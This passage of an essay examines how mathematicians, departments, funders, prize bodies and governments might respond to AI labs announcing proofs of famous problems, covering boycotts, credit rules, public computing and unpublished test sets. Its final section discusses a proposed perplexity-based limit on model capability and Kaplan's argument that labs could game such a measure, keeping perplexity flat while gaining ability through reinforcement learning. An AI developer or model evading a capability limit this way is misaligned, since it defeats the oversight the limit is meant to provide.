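The day after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. AHM (2026) pointed out that the company had invoked the Advisory Group while ignoring the group's first request, and called the posting of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power". Tao, who had signed the medallists' declaration, republished AHM's statement on his blog, where it could reach far more mathematicians.

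A refusal can achieve more when the company needs people's cooperation. The Mathathon needed participants and goodwill, and OpenAI withdrew from it after mathematicians objected. A company can run an internal model on a list of published problems without either, and Lean has removed much of the need for people to grade the proofs.

The Yang–Mills review shows that companies still need experts for some judgements. Lean could check that the proof was valid, but the physicists had to decide whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. If every qualified person refused such work, the company would find it harder to make credible claims about specialised results, but it could still make the claims, and the public would lose an independent check on them.

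Hairer argues that refusing would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. This is a risk in public debate, but it doesn't settle what each mathematician should do. A mathematician can give public advice to every lab while declining private work for any of them. A boycott would also be harder for some mathematicians than others. A tenured professor can give up free access to a model fairly easily, but a doctoral student may be competing with people who still use it.

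### Departments, funders and prizes

Universities can decide how AI solutions affect researchers' careers, even though they don't choose which problems the labs work on. Thirty-two mathematicians from academia, government and industry discussed this at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from giving most credit to the first proof of a result, particularly when AI tools can find the argument with little work. It also recommends recognising good questions, formalization, and the work of turning an important AI proof into readable mathematics.

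Two of the proposals would directly help people like Clara, the invented doctoral student who lost her problem to a lab. The participants want departments to value independent proofs and partial progress even where AI-generated work overlaps with them. If hiring committees did this, a lab's announcement would harm Clara much less. The participants also suggest that departments accept research statements that don't mention future plans. Applicants would no longer have to describe their best unfinished ideas to committees at several universities.

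These are recommendations, and departments have good reason to hesitate. A committee that credits a second proof has to decide whether the candidate found it independently, and the participants acknowledge that the changes may increase the burden on faculty for a while. But departments have the most direct control over the third link in the causal chain, because they decide what to reward after a demonstration.

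Funders have less influence over the labs. They could, for example, make grants conditional on mathematicians who work with a lab publishing how they chose their problems and how many attempts failed, but this would affect the lab only if it wanted their help. Funders also can't easily outspend a lab. Willison estimates that the tokens OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes would have cost a customer $15 million, the same amount as the entire budget of the programme that the Simons Foundation announced with OpenAI and Anthropic.

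A $1 million Millennium Prize is small by the same standard. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, revised in 2018, require that a solution appear in a suitable publication, that at least two years pass and that mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof therefore could not qualify before September 2028. These rules reward careful checking but have little influence on a company that gets its publicity on the day of the announcement.

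The Institute could still change what it rewards. It could require an account of the proof that specialists can read, or divide the money between whoever finds the proof and whoever makes it understandable. For a young mathematician, even a tenth of the prize would be $100,000 and a strong line on a CV. Arthur Jaffe, one of the five Yang–Mills reviewers, wrote the official description of that problem with Witten. Such descriptions now also determine what a computer has to check, so whoever writes a future prize list will need to define a solution more precisely.

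### Public computing and tests that mathematicians set

Public computing could reduce the field's dependence on the labs. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) made recommendations on intellectual autonomy and academic infrastructure in March. Governments, universities and charities would have to provide most of the money, and its effect would depend on the kind of problem it was spent on. At $100 per problem, within the range Tao gives for First Proof, $1 million would pay for attempts on 10,000 ordinary research questions, but it would cover only a fifteenth of the estimated cost of the Navier–Stokes run.

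Mathematicians with their own computing could repeat some of the labs' experiments, publish the failures and choose problems that matter to the field, but they would also need a strong model to run. Public computing would not preserve the stock of open problems, since academics would use it to solve them.

Testing AI systems on questions that are already solved but unpublished would preserve the stock of open problems, because an AI success would not take one away from a doctoral student. The second round of First Proof, which Tao has reported on, was such a test, with four AI systems and ten problems. Mathematicians chose the questions in advance, so nobody could hide the failures.

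However, ten questions give only a rough measure. If a system solves seven of them, its true success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A larger test would narrow the range, but its authors would have to write more questions and keep the answers private until the test ended. The earlier protein science example suggests what this might cost. CASP's federal grant for 2024 was about 4% of the $15 million programme.

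Making labs care about the result is harder. An unpublished lemma has no history for a newspaper to describe, so a lab seeking attention will still prefer a famous conjecture. CASP and the Olympiad attracted labs anyway because the contests themselves had become prestigious. Mathematicians could try to make First Proof prestigious too, by treating a good score there as better evidence of ability than an announcement on a company's website. Giving labs another way to look impressive may work better than asking them not to seek attention.

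### What governments influence

AI law has little direct influence on which mathematical problems labs use for demonstrations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It has no rules on which theorems they attempt, and it largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, when most demonstrations with internal models take place.

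Government science programmes have more influence because they can offer AI labs prestigious problems together with data and laboratories. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026), OpenAI promised $4 million worth of its coding tool for about 2,000 researchers, or $2,000 each, and $3 million in access to its models for two large campaigns.

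One campaign would look for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. The other, called "An Atlas of the Machine-Accessible Frontier", would identify where AI can already make scientific advances using existing knowledge, data and computing. The atlas could help students avoid problems that a model is about to solve, but it could also lead them to abandon whole subjects too early, particularly if the authors don't update it as models improve. It could affect a field more than a single showcase would, because funders would have a list of topics to act on.

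OpenAI wrote that laboratories and universities can define the important problems, and that researchers should choose the questions and methods. Two months later, it chose its own targets in mathematics. One explanation is that a company can try a published conjecture without anyone's permission, but needs a national laboratory's equipment to test a new material. Researchers in experimental fields therefore have bargaining power that mathematicians lack.

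### When labs choose a yardstick for themselves

AI companies have begun to argue about how a measure would change their behaviour. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far their models may surpass people, and exceed each limit only once they can show that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

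Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the word, or part of a word, that actually comes next. If the model gives each correct word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. If that probability rises to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. When the probabilities vary, the typical value is their geometric mean. For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4, so the perplexity is 4.

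Developers normally want a low perplexity score, but under a limit, a lab close to the threshold would want to avoid a lower score while still making its model as useful as possible. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it as a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

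The multitask model predicts the same shift when two tasks compete for effort. If a limit makes better text prediction less valuable to a lab, the lab can put more effort into training its language model to write software or prove theorems. The language model's perplexity might hardly change, even though it could do much more.

Kaplan works for a competitor and was making a forecast, so his reply doesn't show how labs would behave under such a limit. But he published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, which makes it less likely that he was simply trying to block the idea. If he is right, a limit meant to slow AI down could give labs another reason to train and test their models on mathematical proofs, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers.
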